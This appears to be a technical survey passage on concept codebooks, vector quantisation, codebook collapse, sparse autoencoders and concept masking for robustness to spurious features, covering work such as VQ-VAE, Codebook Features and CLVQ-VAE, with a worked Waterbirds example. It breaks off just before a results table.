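# Concept codebooks and concept masking as ways to make neural networks robust

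## What a concept codebook is and what masking a concept does

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The vector, or grid of vectors, that one layer passes to the next is a latent representation of the input. A concept codebook is a finite list of vectors, learned from data, that can be used to approximately rebuild these representations. Masking a concept means removing one of the codebook's vectors from the rebuilt representation and running the rest of the network on what remains.

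Researchers mask concepts to find out what a network's answers depend on, and sometimes to change that dependence. For example, an image classifier may learn to rely on the background as well as the object, and then fail under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from its training data. If the background has its own entry in the codebook, a researcher can delete that entry and check whether the classifier's answer changes. However, it is far from certain that the background will have its own entry.

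### Rebuilding a latent representation from codes

In an image network, the latent representation is usually a grid with one vector for each region of the picture. Single numbers in those vectors rarely mean much. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov et al., 2024) reports that most methods that look for more interpretable features store a concept as a direction in the space of latent vectors or as the centre of a cluster. With labelled pictures, one can fit a linear classifier to separate the latent vectors of pictures with and without a beak, then use its weights as the direction for "beak". If there are no labels, one can cluster the latent vectors and inspect the clusters. Clustering takes less work, but somebody still has to work out what each cluster means, and some clusters may not mean anything.

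Codebooks come from clustering. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *DNN-GP*, use the term "concept codebook" for the code list of an image autoencoder and describe each entry as a prototype for a cluster of similar features. This sense of "concept" is weaker than the usual one in the literature that Lee and colleagues review, where a concept is something a person can name. A concept in a codebook is a recurring pattern in latent representations, stored as a vector, and people may or may not have a name for it.

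The standard way to learn such a list is vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry, or code. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) built this step into a network called the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An encoder maps the input x to a latent vector z (for an image, to a grid of them). The quantiser replaces z with the closest code, e, and a decoder then has to reproduce x from e alone. In one experiment, the network compressed 128 × 128 colour images into 32 × 32 grids of codes from a codebook of 512. The grids took about 43 times fewer bits than the images, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals.

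In a test on speech, such codes partly matched human categories. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on raw audio, without transcripts, and then paired each code with the phoneme it most often accompanied. This pairing gave the right phoneme, out of 41, in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for a random latent space. Masking "the code for p" in that model would therefore remove something that only loosely matches that phoneme.

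### The VQ-VAE loss, term by term

For a single latent vector, training minimises

L = −log p(x | e) + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The 2017 paper omits the minus sign from the first term; *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) has the sign right. The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which leaves the value inside the brackets unchanged but makes the optimiser treat it as a constant.

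The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the encoder and the decoder. It is small when the decoder, given only the code, assigns high probability to the true input, and in practice it is often the squared error between the input and its reconstruction. The second term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the chosen code. Apart from the factor β, the last two terms have the same value and differ only in which vector they move. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

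One difficulty remains. If z shifts a little, the nearest code usually stays the same, so the derivative of the quantisation step is zero almost everywhere, and the encoder would get nothing from the reconstruction loss. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's input e directly onto z. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, write the output of the quantiser as

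z + sg(e − z)

In the forward pass, this expression equals e. In the backward pass, the bracketed part is a constant, so the derivative with respect to z is 1 and the gradient passes through the quantiser unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong because it belongs to the point e, but the optimiser applies it at z. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as biased but effective. The codes receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so they need a separate loss.

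Many implementations drop the codebook loss in favour of a running average. The idea, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains it, is that each code should sit at the mean of the encoder outputs that map to it. Training only sees a small batch of data at a time, so the algorithm keeps a running count N and a running sum m for each code. If n outputs in the current batch select the code, and s is their sum, then

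N ← γN + (1 − γ)n,  m ← γm + (1 − γ)s,  e = m / N

with γ around 0.99.

### Why codes fall out of use

If no output in the batch selects a code, n and s are both zero, N and m shrink by the same factor, and e does not change. The codebook loss also leaves the code unchanged, because an unselected code does not appear in it. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) finds that both update rules leave codes unassigned, especially in large codebooks. Leaving a code unchanged is a problem because the encoder keeps changing.

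Lu, Koyun and colleagues explain how codes can die because the encoder changes during training. Suppose every code starts at the centre of its own cluster, and the network trains on one image. The code for that image moves towards the image's latent vector. The encoder's weights also change, and since every image goes through the same weights, the latent vectors of all the other images shift while their codes do not. When a second image comes up, its latent vector may be closer to a different code. Its old code then gets no update, the encoder's outputs drift further from it, and the code is dead. Larger batches should slow this down because more codes get an update at each step, and the group reports that its experiments with batch size support this.

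Two feedback loops make matters worse. *VP-VAE* (2026) describes one, in which codes that are already frequent attract still more of the encoder's outputs. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, describes the other. As codes die, the remaining ones fit the encoder's outputs less well, so the gap between z and e widens. This makes the straight-through gradient less accurate, and the encoder drifts more.

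Most of a codebook can go unused. Lu, Guo and colleagues tested models with 65,536 codes each on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard model, VQGAN, used 1.4% of its codes, about 900, on the validation images. With running averages the share was 4.5%. Several newer methods reach 100%. Some re-initialise dead codes with current encoder outputs. Others store codes in fewer dimensions or generate the whole codebook through a shared transformation, so that an update to one code moves them all. One variant went from 1.4% with 128-dimensional codes to 100% with 8-dimensional ones. NSVQ also moves nearby unselected codes along with the selected ones and later freezes the encoder. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) still lists this problem, usually called codebook collapse, among the field's longstanding difficulties.

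Papers disagree somewhat about what causes codebook collapse. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* attributes it largely to initialisation, because in its synthetic experiments collapse eased only when the codes started out distributed like the encoder's outputs. *Beyond Stationarity* argues that a codebook loses codes even from such a start. Good initialisation probably helps, but it cannot be enough while the encoder keeps training.

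High usage does not guarantee good codes, either. *Group-Wise Optimization for Self-Extensible Codebooks in Vector Quantized Models* (2025) compared ordinary quantisation with a method that moves all codes jointly and concluded that the joint method used more codes but worse ones. These figures also don't show whether a codebook is suitable for masking, because they measure how well it reconstructs images. A codebook can reconstruct images well with a single code for "wing over water", but masking the water in that code would also remove the wing. A codebook with few live codes seems more likely to contain such mixtures, since each code has to represent more of what appears in the images.

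### Sparse sums instead of nearest codes

A sparse autoencoder avoids having to choose one code per vector. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write a latent vector x as

x = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + b + ε

The vectors n₁, n₂ and so on come from a large learned dictionary, and each has length 1. The coefficients f give the strength of each feature in this input, b is a fixed offset, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A common variant keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

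If one region of an image contains both feathers and water, a sparse sum can include a feather vector and a water vector, each at its own strength. A quantiser with one code per region has to drop one of them or use a code that blends the two. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) takes a middle approach, replacing a latent vector with the unweighted sum of the k codes most similar to it, so each code is either fully on or fully off. The sparse sum is flexible, but it can still have hundreds of active features for one image region, and any part of a concept that ends up in ε stays in the network if the researcher adds ε back after masking.

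### Masking, and the choices it involves

Both kinds of rebuilt representation have the form

z = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …

where a is 0 or 1 for codes and a graded number for a sparse autoencoder. Masking concept j means replacing the piece aⱼeⱼ with some other value r and recomputing everything downstream.

Zero is the obvious value for r, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, with no reason to think it marks a network's resting state. An unusual zero can even act as a signal, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues, and the average over the training data is a better stand-in for missing information because it is the best general guess at an unknown value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two while cutting language models down to the parts that one task needs. Replacing values with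 zero was so disruptive that the cut-down model had to keep more parts to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds further options, including the value from a randomly drawn input and the constant that gives the lowest loss.

All four papers study components of language models, such as attention heads, rather than codes. The worry applies to codes too, since a zero can be just as unlike the inputs that the later layers of an image classifier were trained on. A codebook also makes it possible to swap in another code. The later layers have processed that code before, so it is unlikely to disrupt them. But swapping water for land shows what the network would do with this bird on land, which may differ from what it would do without a background.

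A concept can be masked at prediction time or during training. Masking at prediction time takes little compute and is easy to undo, but the weights are fixed, so the network loses something it was trained to use. If the concept is masked during training, the remaining weights can learn to get the answer from what is left, though this requires a new training run.

A person or an algorithm also has to choose which concept to mask. A person can look at the inputs that activate each code and decide which codes are irrelevant, but this is slow and depends on the codes being interpretable. Scoring the concepts automatically is faster. *Concept-Based Masking*, a defence against adversarial patches (small image regions that an attacker has altered to force a wrong answer), suppresses the concepts that most influence the prediction, without having to locate the patch. This makes sense if the attack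 works by making one concept overwhelmingly influential, but it is risky as a general rule, because the most influential concept in a classifier that works correctly should be the right one.

Masking has two uses that are easily confused. One is to test whether a model relies on a concept, by removing only that concept and checking whether the answer changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example with the Tropical Kingbird, which has a yellow chest. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the classifier's answer to Gray Kingbird, a similar species with a gray chest. The classifier therefore relied on yellow feathers, as it should. The test can show that a model relies on a concept, but a person still has to judge whether that reliance is bad.

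The other use of masking is repair, which aims to make the classifier perform better. *TExplain* (2023) masks areas of the image rather than codes. It finds training pictures of birds in which something other than a bird dominates the classifier's features, masks the corresponding area, and reports better accuracy on the kind of picture the classifier had handled worst. A claim of repair has to be supported by measured accuracy rather than by a flipped answer.

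### Waterbirds, and what counts as spurious

The usual definition of that kind of accuracy comes with a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of their original photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over ocean or lake and 5% in front of forest, and for landbirds the proportions are reversed. Bird type and background together make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

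The bird's appearance is an essential feature because it still predicts the label when the surroundings change. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Whether a feature is essential or spurious depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat, the lake would be essential and the duck would be spurious, though still a very useful hint.

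In the test set, half of each bird type appears on each background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The average can be this much higher because they weight it by each group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) confirms that standard training fails on this group. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Presumably it memorised those 56 and kept using the background to classify the rest.

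Worst-group accuracy covers only the spurious features that someone has labeled, so a classifier that relied on image sharpness, for example, could score well on all four groups. Researchers also commonly use worst-group accuracy on held-out data to choose their training settings, so a method that needs no background labels in training may still depend on them for tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy as a main result, but also tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels and then changes the mix of images inside the smallest group. One competing method, slightly ahead on the original data, lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy under that change, which suggests that good performance on one set of 56 birds may not reliably predict performance on another.

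### A worked example

For example, a codebook could have three codes in two dimensions: waterbird wing (1, 0), water (0, 1) and land (0, −1). An image of a waterbird at sea produces two latent vectors, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.1). The first vector's squared distance is 0.02 to the wing code and at least 1.62 to the others, so the wing code replaces it. The second vector's squared distance is 0.05 to the water code and at least 1.85 to the others, so the water code replaces it. The sum of the two codes is (1, 1).

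A classifier multiplies this sum by the weights (0.5, 2) and predicts "waterbird" if the score exceeds 1.5. The score is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the prediction is correct. Masking the water code sets it to zero. The sum becomes (1, 0), the score drops to 0.5, and the prediction changes to "landbird". The bird has not changed, so the classifier was relying on the background.

The table shows the same classifier on the other groups, assuming a landbird adds nothing to the sum. The last column is for a different classifier, trained with backgrounds masked, which has weights (2, 0) and the same threshold.

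| Image | Sum of codes | Weights (0.5, 2) | Weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 2.5, correct | 2, correct |
| Same, water masked | (1, 0) | 0.5, wrong | 2, correct |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1.5, wrong | 2, correct |
| Same, land masked | (1, 0) | 0.5, wrong | 2, correct |
| Landbird on water | (0, 1) | 2, wrong | 0, correct |
| Same, water masked | (0, 0) | 0, correct | 0, correct |
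| Landbird on land | (0, −1) | −2, correct | 0, correct |
| Same, land masked | (0, 0) | 0, correct | 0, correct |

Masking the background at prediction time shows that the classifier relies on it, but fixing the problem also requires changing some part of the classifier. The waterbird on land scores −1.5, and removing the land code raises its score only to 0.5, which is still below the threshold. With every background masked, the first classifier labels every bird a landbird. This helps landbirds on water, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero. The wing still raises the score, but not enough to reach a threshold suited to scores that include the background. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would classify all four groups correctly, as long as the backgrounds stayed masked.

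The replacement value matters even in a model this small. Zero is harmless here because the codes for land and water happen to be exact opposites. Using the training average instead would have the effect of a weak forest background. Going by the published Waterbirds proportions, roughly three quarters of the training images show land, so the average background code is about (0, −0.48). Replacing the water code with this average gives a score of −0.46.

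Choosing which concept to mask by its influence works no better when the classifier is sound. With weights (0.5, 2), water contributes 2 to the score and wing only 0.5, so this rule would mask water. With weights (2, 0), it would mask wing, and the waterbird would score 0 and be classified as a landbird.

The repaired weights also depend on the initial weights. While backgrounds are masked, the second coordinate is always zero, so the second weight receives no gradient and stays at its initial value. Training from (0, 0) can arrive at (2, 0), but training from the old classifier's (0.5, 2) arrives at something like (2, 2) unless a penalty on large weights shrinks the second one. The (2, 2) classifier gets all four groups right with the mask on, but without it a waterbird on land scores 2 − 2 = 0 and is again classified as a landbird.

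## Codebook Features: language models whose hidden states are replaced by codes

A VQ-VAE has codes only between its encoder and decoder. In October 2023, Tamkin and colleagues introduced Codebook Features, which puts codebooks at every layer of a language model and then trains the model further to work with the information the codes preserve. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Work on making codes part of a language model's own computation began with this paper, and later work has tested several of its design choices separately.

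### Where the codebooks sit

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The models here are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which later layers read. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of every attention head, every MLP block, or both. The codes restrict what these components can write into the residual stream, which has no codebook of its own. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still write ordinary continuous vectors.

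The codebook compares the component's output a with every code c by cosine similarity,

sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

and passes on the plain sum of the k codes with the highest similarity. For example, let a be (3, 1) and let the codes be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The similarities are about 0.95, 0.32, 0.89 and −0.95. With k = 2, the codebook picks (1, 0) and (1, 1) and outputs (2, 1). An input of (6, 2) gives exactly the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length. If the length of the vector told the rest of the network how strongly a feature was present, that information is gone, unless the model learns to express it through the choice of codes.

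Grouped codebooks split the vector into equal chunks and give each chunk its own smaller codebook, which allows many more combinations. With two chunks, 100 codes per chunk, and one active code in each, 200 stored half-length vectors can produce 10,000 different outputs. Tamkin and colleagues used 16 chunks for the MLP blocks of their larger model, where raising k in a single codebook had brought diminishing returns.

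### Fine-tuning through the bottleneck

Training starts from an existing language model and minimises

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg(a))

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, C(a) is the codebook's output, MSE is the mean squared error and λ is 1. The second term resembles the codebook loss of the VQ-VAE. Without it, the codes can grow and make training unstable, since their length has no effect on which codes the model picks. There is no commitment loss. Tamkin and colleagues found that they had to keep this term's gradient away from the input to avoid damaging the model's capabilities. The selected codes also learn from the prediction loss, which the codes of a VQ-VAE do not.

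The whole network trains along with the codes, and accuracy is much lower otherwise. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the 410-million-parameter model predicts 50.5% of next tokens correctly without codebooks. With codebooks on its attention heads and everything trained together, accuracy is 46.2% in the ablation study. It falls to 31.2% if only the codes train and the rest of the model is frozen, and to 28.4% if the codes train only to reconstruct the vectors. The researchers did not tune each variant exhaustively, so the exact gaps may be somewhat off, but they are large.

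So the codes are a poor substitute for the original model's representations, and they work because the network changes to suit them. As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, whatever a researcher learns from the codes is about a new network, which may not compute things the way the old one did. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) instead learn codes from the representations of an already trained model.

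*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a finished model, inserts it, and then adapts the model to it by training small additions to the model's weights. This removed 30% to 55% of the prediction loss that the autoencoder had added. Adapting a model to its dictionary therefore seems to help with graded features as well as codes that are only on or off.

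### What the bottleneck costs

The table gives results on natural text. TinyStories is a set of simple children's stories, and its model has one layer and 21 million parameters. The WikiText model has 24 layers. Each codebook holds 10,000 codes by default. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the true next token, so lower is better.

| Data | Codebooks on | k | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
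|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | none | – | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories | attention heads | 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories | MLP block | 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText-103 | none | – | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText-103 | attention heads | 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| WikiText-103 | attention heads | 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| WikiText-103 | MLP blocks | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| WikiText-103 | MLP blocks, 16 groups | 64 | 2.57 | 48.46% |

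The models in the rows without codebooks were fine-tuned on the same data as the codebook models, so the comparison is fair. Because of this extra training, even the k = 8 version has a lower loss than the original TinyStories model, which had a loss of 1.82.

Whether the drop in performance is "modest", as the paper calls it, depends on the model. One MLP codebook in a one-layer model does not measurably reduce performance. Twenty-four of them lower accuracy by 8 percentage points, perhaps because each layer has to work from the rounded output of the layers before it. Grouping recovers about 6 of those points. The k = 8 attention model performs about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (loss 2.72, accuracy 46.75%), so the bottleneck cancels the benefit of having two and a half times as many parameters.

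Codebooks also slow the model down. A 70-million-parameter model generated text 51.5% more slowly with codebooks, and the 410-million-parameter model 68.9% more slowly. A fast search library reduced the slowdowns to 34.9% and 51.5%. The objections in *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) include the loss of speed and the changes to the standard architecture, which make the method harder to combine with existing software.

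### Codes for the states of a known machine

Nobody knows the full list of features that a model ought to represent in natural text, so Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset for which they knew the list. A simulated machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to one of them with equal probability. The model receives the digits of the state numbers one at a time, without separators. To predict well, it has to infer which two digits form a state and which states can follow.

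Since the successors are random, no model can predict every digit correctly, and the lowest possible loss is about 1.15 per digit (half the natural logarithm of 10). A more informative measure is the share of transitions in the model's own output that the machine allows. The network is a four-layer transformer.

| Codebooks on | k | Codes in each | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
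| none | – | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.39% |
| attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

A model can fail seriously even when its loss rises only slightly. With k = 1 throughout, the loss is only 0.09 higher than without codebooks, but more than a third of the transitions are invalid. Tamkin and colleagues chose to analyse this model, presumably because one code per component is easiest to interpret.

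Some codes in the model's last three MLP layers respond to a single state. Code 2543 in one of these layers, for example, is active on the 0 of state 40 and not on other zeros. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron with a threshold set to catch the same share of cases. Other codes respond to a state together with the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 neurons in a layer, so each combination could not have its own neuron. Neural networks commonly handle this by using the same neurons to represent many features, which researchers call superposition, and here the codes separated those features.

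The separation is clearest early in the network. In later layers, more codes respond to several states at once, and the states that share a code tend to have similar successors. Some sharing is unavoidable, because the last MLP layer used only 247 of its 10,000 codes, but the similar successors suggest that later codes group states by what the model is about to predict. Masking state 40 in those layers could therefore remove other states too, and the label "state 40" would not fully describe the code.

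To test whether the model uses these codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state and recomputed the rest of the network. They did this for 500 random pairs of states. When they changed the codes in all the MLP layers, the predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. This is good causal evidence that the codes do what their labels suggest, although the model had learned the machine's rules rather badly. The model also stores the state in several layers, so masking only one of them leaves most of the information in place.

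### Steering text by switching codes on

The true features in the language models are unknown, so the group looked for codes by their behaviour. They selected codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, read other passages that activated the same codes, and kept the codes that seemed to follow a topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the k = 8 attention model generated text. In one version, the topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in each head that had a topic code. In the other, it replaced all eight.

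The share of WikiText samples that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when one code was replaced and to 95% when all were. For songs, the share rose from 20% to 32.5% and then 85%. Replacing one code per head was often enough in the one-layer TinyStories model, where mentions of fire rose from 2.5% to 100% and mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%. The topic often appeared many words into the text, at a point where it fitted. In the version published in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues add that they could steer the gender of pronouns.

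Success was measured crudely, by using a word list to judge whether a text was on topic. For video games, the list contained only the word "game". All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 samples per condition. The group also describes the steered stories as often incoherent, but the paper has no score for how much steering reduces coherence. The codes can clearly bring up a topic, but it is less clear that they do so without harming the rest of the text.

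Activating a code also does not show what masking it would do. If activating a football code produces text about football, the code is sufficient to bring up the topic, but the model may still be able to write about football without it, using other codes or the uncoded MLP blocks. The state-machine experiment is closer to a masking test because it removes the old state's code as well as adding the new one.

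Neither experiment measures robustness to spurious features. In the state machine, the next state depends only on the current state, so the model has no misleading cue to pick up. The steering experiments have no correct answer. A test of robustness would need a measure like worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Tamkin and colleagues propose using codes to see what changes inside an image model when an adversarial example makes it mistake a cat for a dog, but they leave all work on images, including this, for the future.

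### How much the codes leave out

A codebook that selects k of its C codes, in no particular order, can pass on at most log₂ of the number of possible selections, measured in bits. With 10,000 codes, the limit is 14 bits for k = 1, 91 bits for k = 8 and 804 bits for k = 100. The paper compares these limits with the 16,384 bits of a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each. That comparison suits the MLP blocks, but a single attention head in the 410-million-parameter model outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits. The reduction for the attention codebooks with k = 8 is therefore about elevenfold, not 180-fold. This is still severe, and unused codes lower the limit further. The 247 codes in use in the last layer of the state-machine model can convey at most 8 bits.

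Using more codes at once lets more information through but makes the hidden states harder to interpret. The WikiText model has 16 attention heads in each of 24 layers, so 3,072 codes are active for every token when k = 8, and 24,576 when k = 64. A person can look up what one code usually responds to, but nobody can interpret the sum of all the active codes. The meaning may also lie in combinations of codes. Tamkin and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that uses codes 1 and 2 together for happiness and codes 1 and 3 together for cars, so masking code 1 would affect both. They think choosing codes by cosine similarity makes such elaborate schemes difficult, which is plausible but untested.

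The evidence that codes are interpretable and the evidence that they cause little loss of performance come mostly from different models. The codes that Tamkin and colleagues interpret and steer belong to the k = 1 state-machine model and the k = 8 attention models, while the results closest to the original performance mostly come from k = 64 and above. Even at k = 8, they say that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance. For simple patterns such as years beginning with 2, codes were on average over 30% more precise than the best neurons, but the group had picked those codes because they looked interpretable. A code can also be active next to the relevant word instead of on it. For example, one code for fighting responds to "the" in some sentences and ignores "quarrel" beside it. *Self-Ablating Transformers* objects that the case for interpretability rests mainly on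 qualitative evidence, which is fair for the language models but less so for the state machine.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) later tested whether on-or-off features are easier to read than graded ones. It trained sparse autoencoders and closely related networks on small language models, with the coefficients either graded or forced to 0 or 1. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The binary features scored higher on average but reconstructed the model's computation less well. Some binary features were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were mostly unreadable. Adjusting the scores for how often each feature was active put the graded features slightly ahead.

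Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations moves into these very frequent features. Their models differ from Codebook Features because they trained the features on a fixed model and chose them by a different rule, so the result may not fully carry over. It still weakens the argument that a code must be clean because it has no varying strength that could hide information. They also removed features in batches and found that, except for two batches of the most readable features, readability had almost no relation to how much the model's predictions worsened. Masking only the codes with a clear meaning may therefore leave much of what the model relies on untouched.

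### Implicit Vector Quantization: codes as a training aid

A codebook can also shape a representation without replacing it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, use a codebook this way in concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then predict the label from the scores. They argue that such a model needs a many-to-many match between image patches and concepts. One patch may bear on several concepts, and the evidence for one concept may lie in several patches. Replacing each patch vector with a single code would work against such a match.

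The paper aims to solve the problem of low-rank collapse. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions they span. According to Papernotes' *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, a third-party summary of the paper, the patch vectors of one image start with a rank of 196 and fall to 70 within the first few passes through the training data. As the rank falls, the vectors for different patches become more alike. If the patches showing the wing and the water have similar vectors, the model cannot easily connect "webbed feet" or "long bill" to the right part of the picture.

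Implicit Vector Quantization (IVQ) finds the nearest code for each patch vector and computes the codebook and commitment losses of the VQ-VAE. It then discards the code and passes on the original vector. The codes influence the network only through the gradient, which pulls each patch vector towards its nearest code during training. A second component, Magnet Attention, gathers the patch vectors into one vector per concept. It divides each patch's weight among the concepts according to how close the patch vector is to each concept's learned vector, so a patch can contribute to several concepts.

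Papernotes reports higher accuracy than earlier concept bottleneck models, with gains ranging from 1.13 percentage points on ImageNet (73.42% against 72.29%) to 3.85 points on a set of breast ultrasound images. The differences in the ablation study are larger. On IDRiD, a set of retinal photographs with unequal class sizes, accuracy averaged over the classes was 45.27% with Magnet Attention alone, 61.25% with IVQ alone and 73.06% with both. Adding IVQ to a model with Magnet Attention therefore raised accuracy by 27.79 points. Papernotes credits IVQ with a gain of 11.81 points, but that is the gain from adding Magnet Attention to a model with IVQ. None of these figures distinguishes essential from spurious features.

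It is less clear why IVQ should prevent collapse. Both IVQ losses would be zero if every patch had the same vector and one code matched it, so these losses do not rule out collapse. Ordinary VQ-VAEs train with the same two terms, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs*, found that they typically use only 4 to 10 dimensions and that forcing them to use more could make them perform worse. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, reported that they use 1% to 2% of full rank. IVQ, however, starts from a pretrained image network, keeps the quantised vectors out of the forward pass, and has other losses that require the model to distinguish concepts. The benefit may depend more on that combination than on the codebook.

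Swapping a code in a Codebook Features language model changes what the later layers receive, but deleting a code from a trained IVQ model has no effect, because the predictions do not pass through the codes. To mask a concept in IVQ, a researcher would have to mask the concept scores instead.

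## Codebooks fitted to a trained language model, and masks that test which concepts it uses

Codebook Features retrains a model around its codes. The alternative is to leave the trained model unchanged, record its activations and learn a codebook from them. The codes then describe the original model, but that model never had to compute with them. They may therefore describe patterns that the model doesn't use, and researchers usually check for this with masking.

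### Necessity and sufficiency

A concept is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. A set of concepts is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the network keeps only that set. A concept can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative if it finds a complaint about either the acting or the plot, and a review contains both kinds. Removing either complaint leaves the label unchanged, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient by itself. If the classifier required both complaints, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient by itself.

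The model may therefore still use a concept that fails a necessity test, and a set of concepts that passes a sufficiency test may be only one of several that would pass.

### CLVQ-VAE: codes that link two layers

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, and separate codebooks for each layer would repeat the same patterns. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CLVQ-VAE, a cross-layer VQ-VAE whose single codebook is trained to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older 12-layer language models, it predicts layer 12's activations from layer 8's.

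The encoder changes the lower layer's activation x only partly:

z = (1 − α)x + α · LN(Wx + b)

LN rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, and α is a learned number that cannot exceed 0.5. During training, the quantiser randomly picks one of the five codes nearest to z, with probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is the code's squared distance from z. A code at squared distance 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one at squared distance 2. The random choice helps keep codes in use, but with 400 codes the effective number in use was only about 139 in the setting the group examined. Tripling the codebook size raised the effective number to 185.

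A six-layer transformer decoder then reconstructs the higher layer from the chosen codes and the encoder's unquantised outputs, which supply low-level detail so that the codes do not have to carry it. Because the decoder can get information without the codes, the quality of the reconstruction is weak evidence about them. The main evidence for the codes comes from the effects of removing them.

Garg and colleagues test removal on film reviews (ERASER-Movie, positive or negative), online comments (Jigsaw, toxic or not) and news articles (AG News, four topics). They fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa for each task and use prompts for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each text, an attribution method picks out the word with the most influence on the model's prediction. The researchers look up that word's code v and remove its direction from a vector x that represents the whole text:

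x′ = x − (x · v / |v|²) v

This operation, called orthogonal projection, deletes the part of x that points along v. A probe, which is a small separate classifier trained on the unaltered vectors, then predicts the label from x′. The more its accuracy falls, the more the concept is assumed to matter.

The main baseline is hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups of activations and uses the centre of the nearest cluster in place of a code. The table gives the relative fall in the probe's accuracy.

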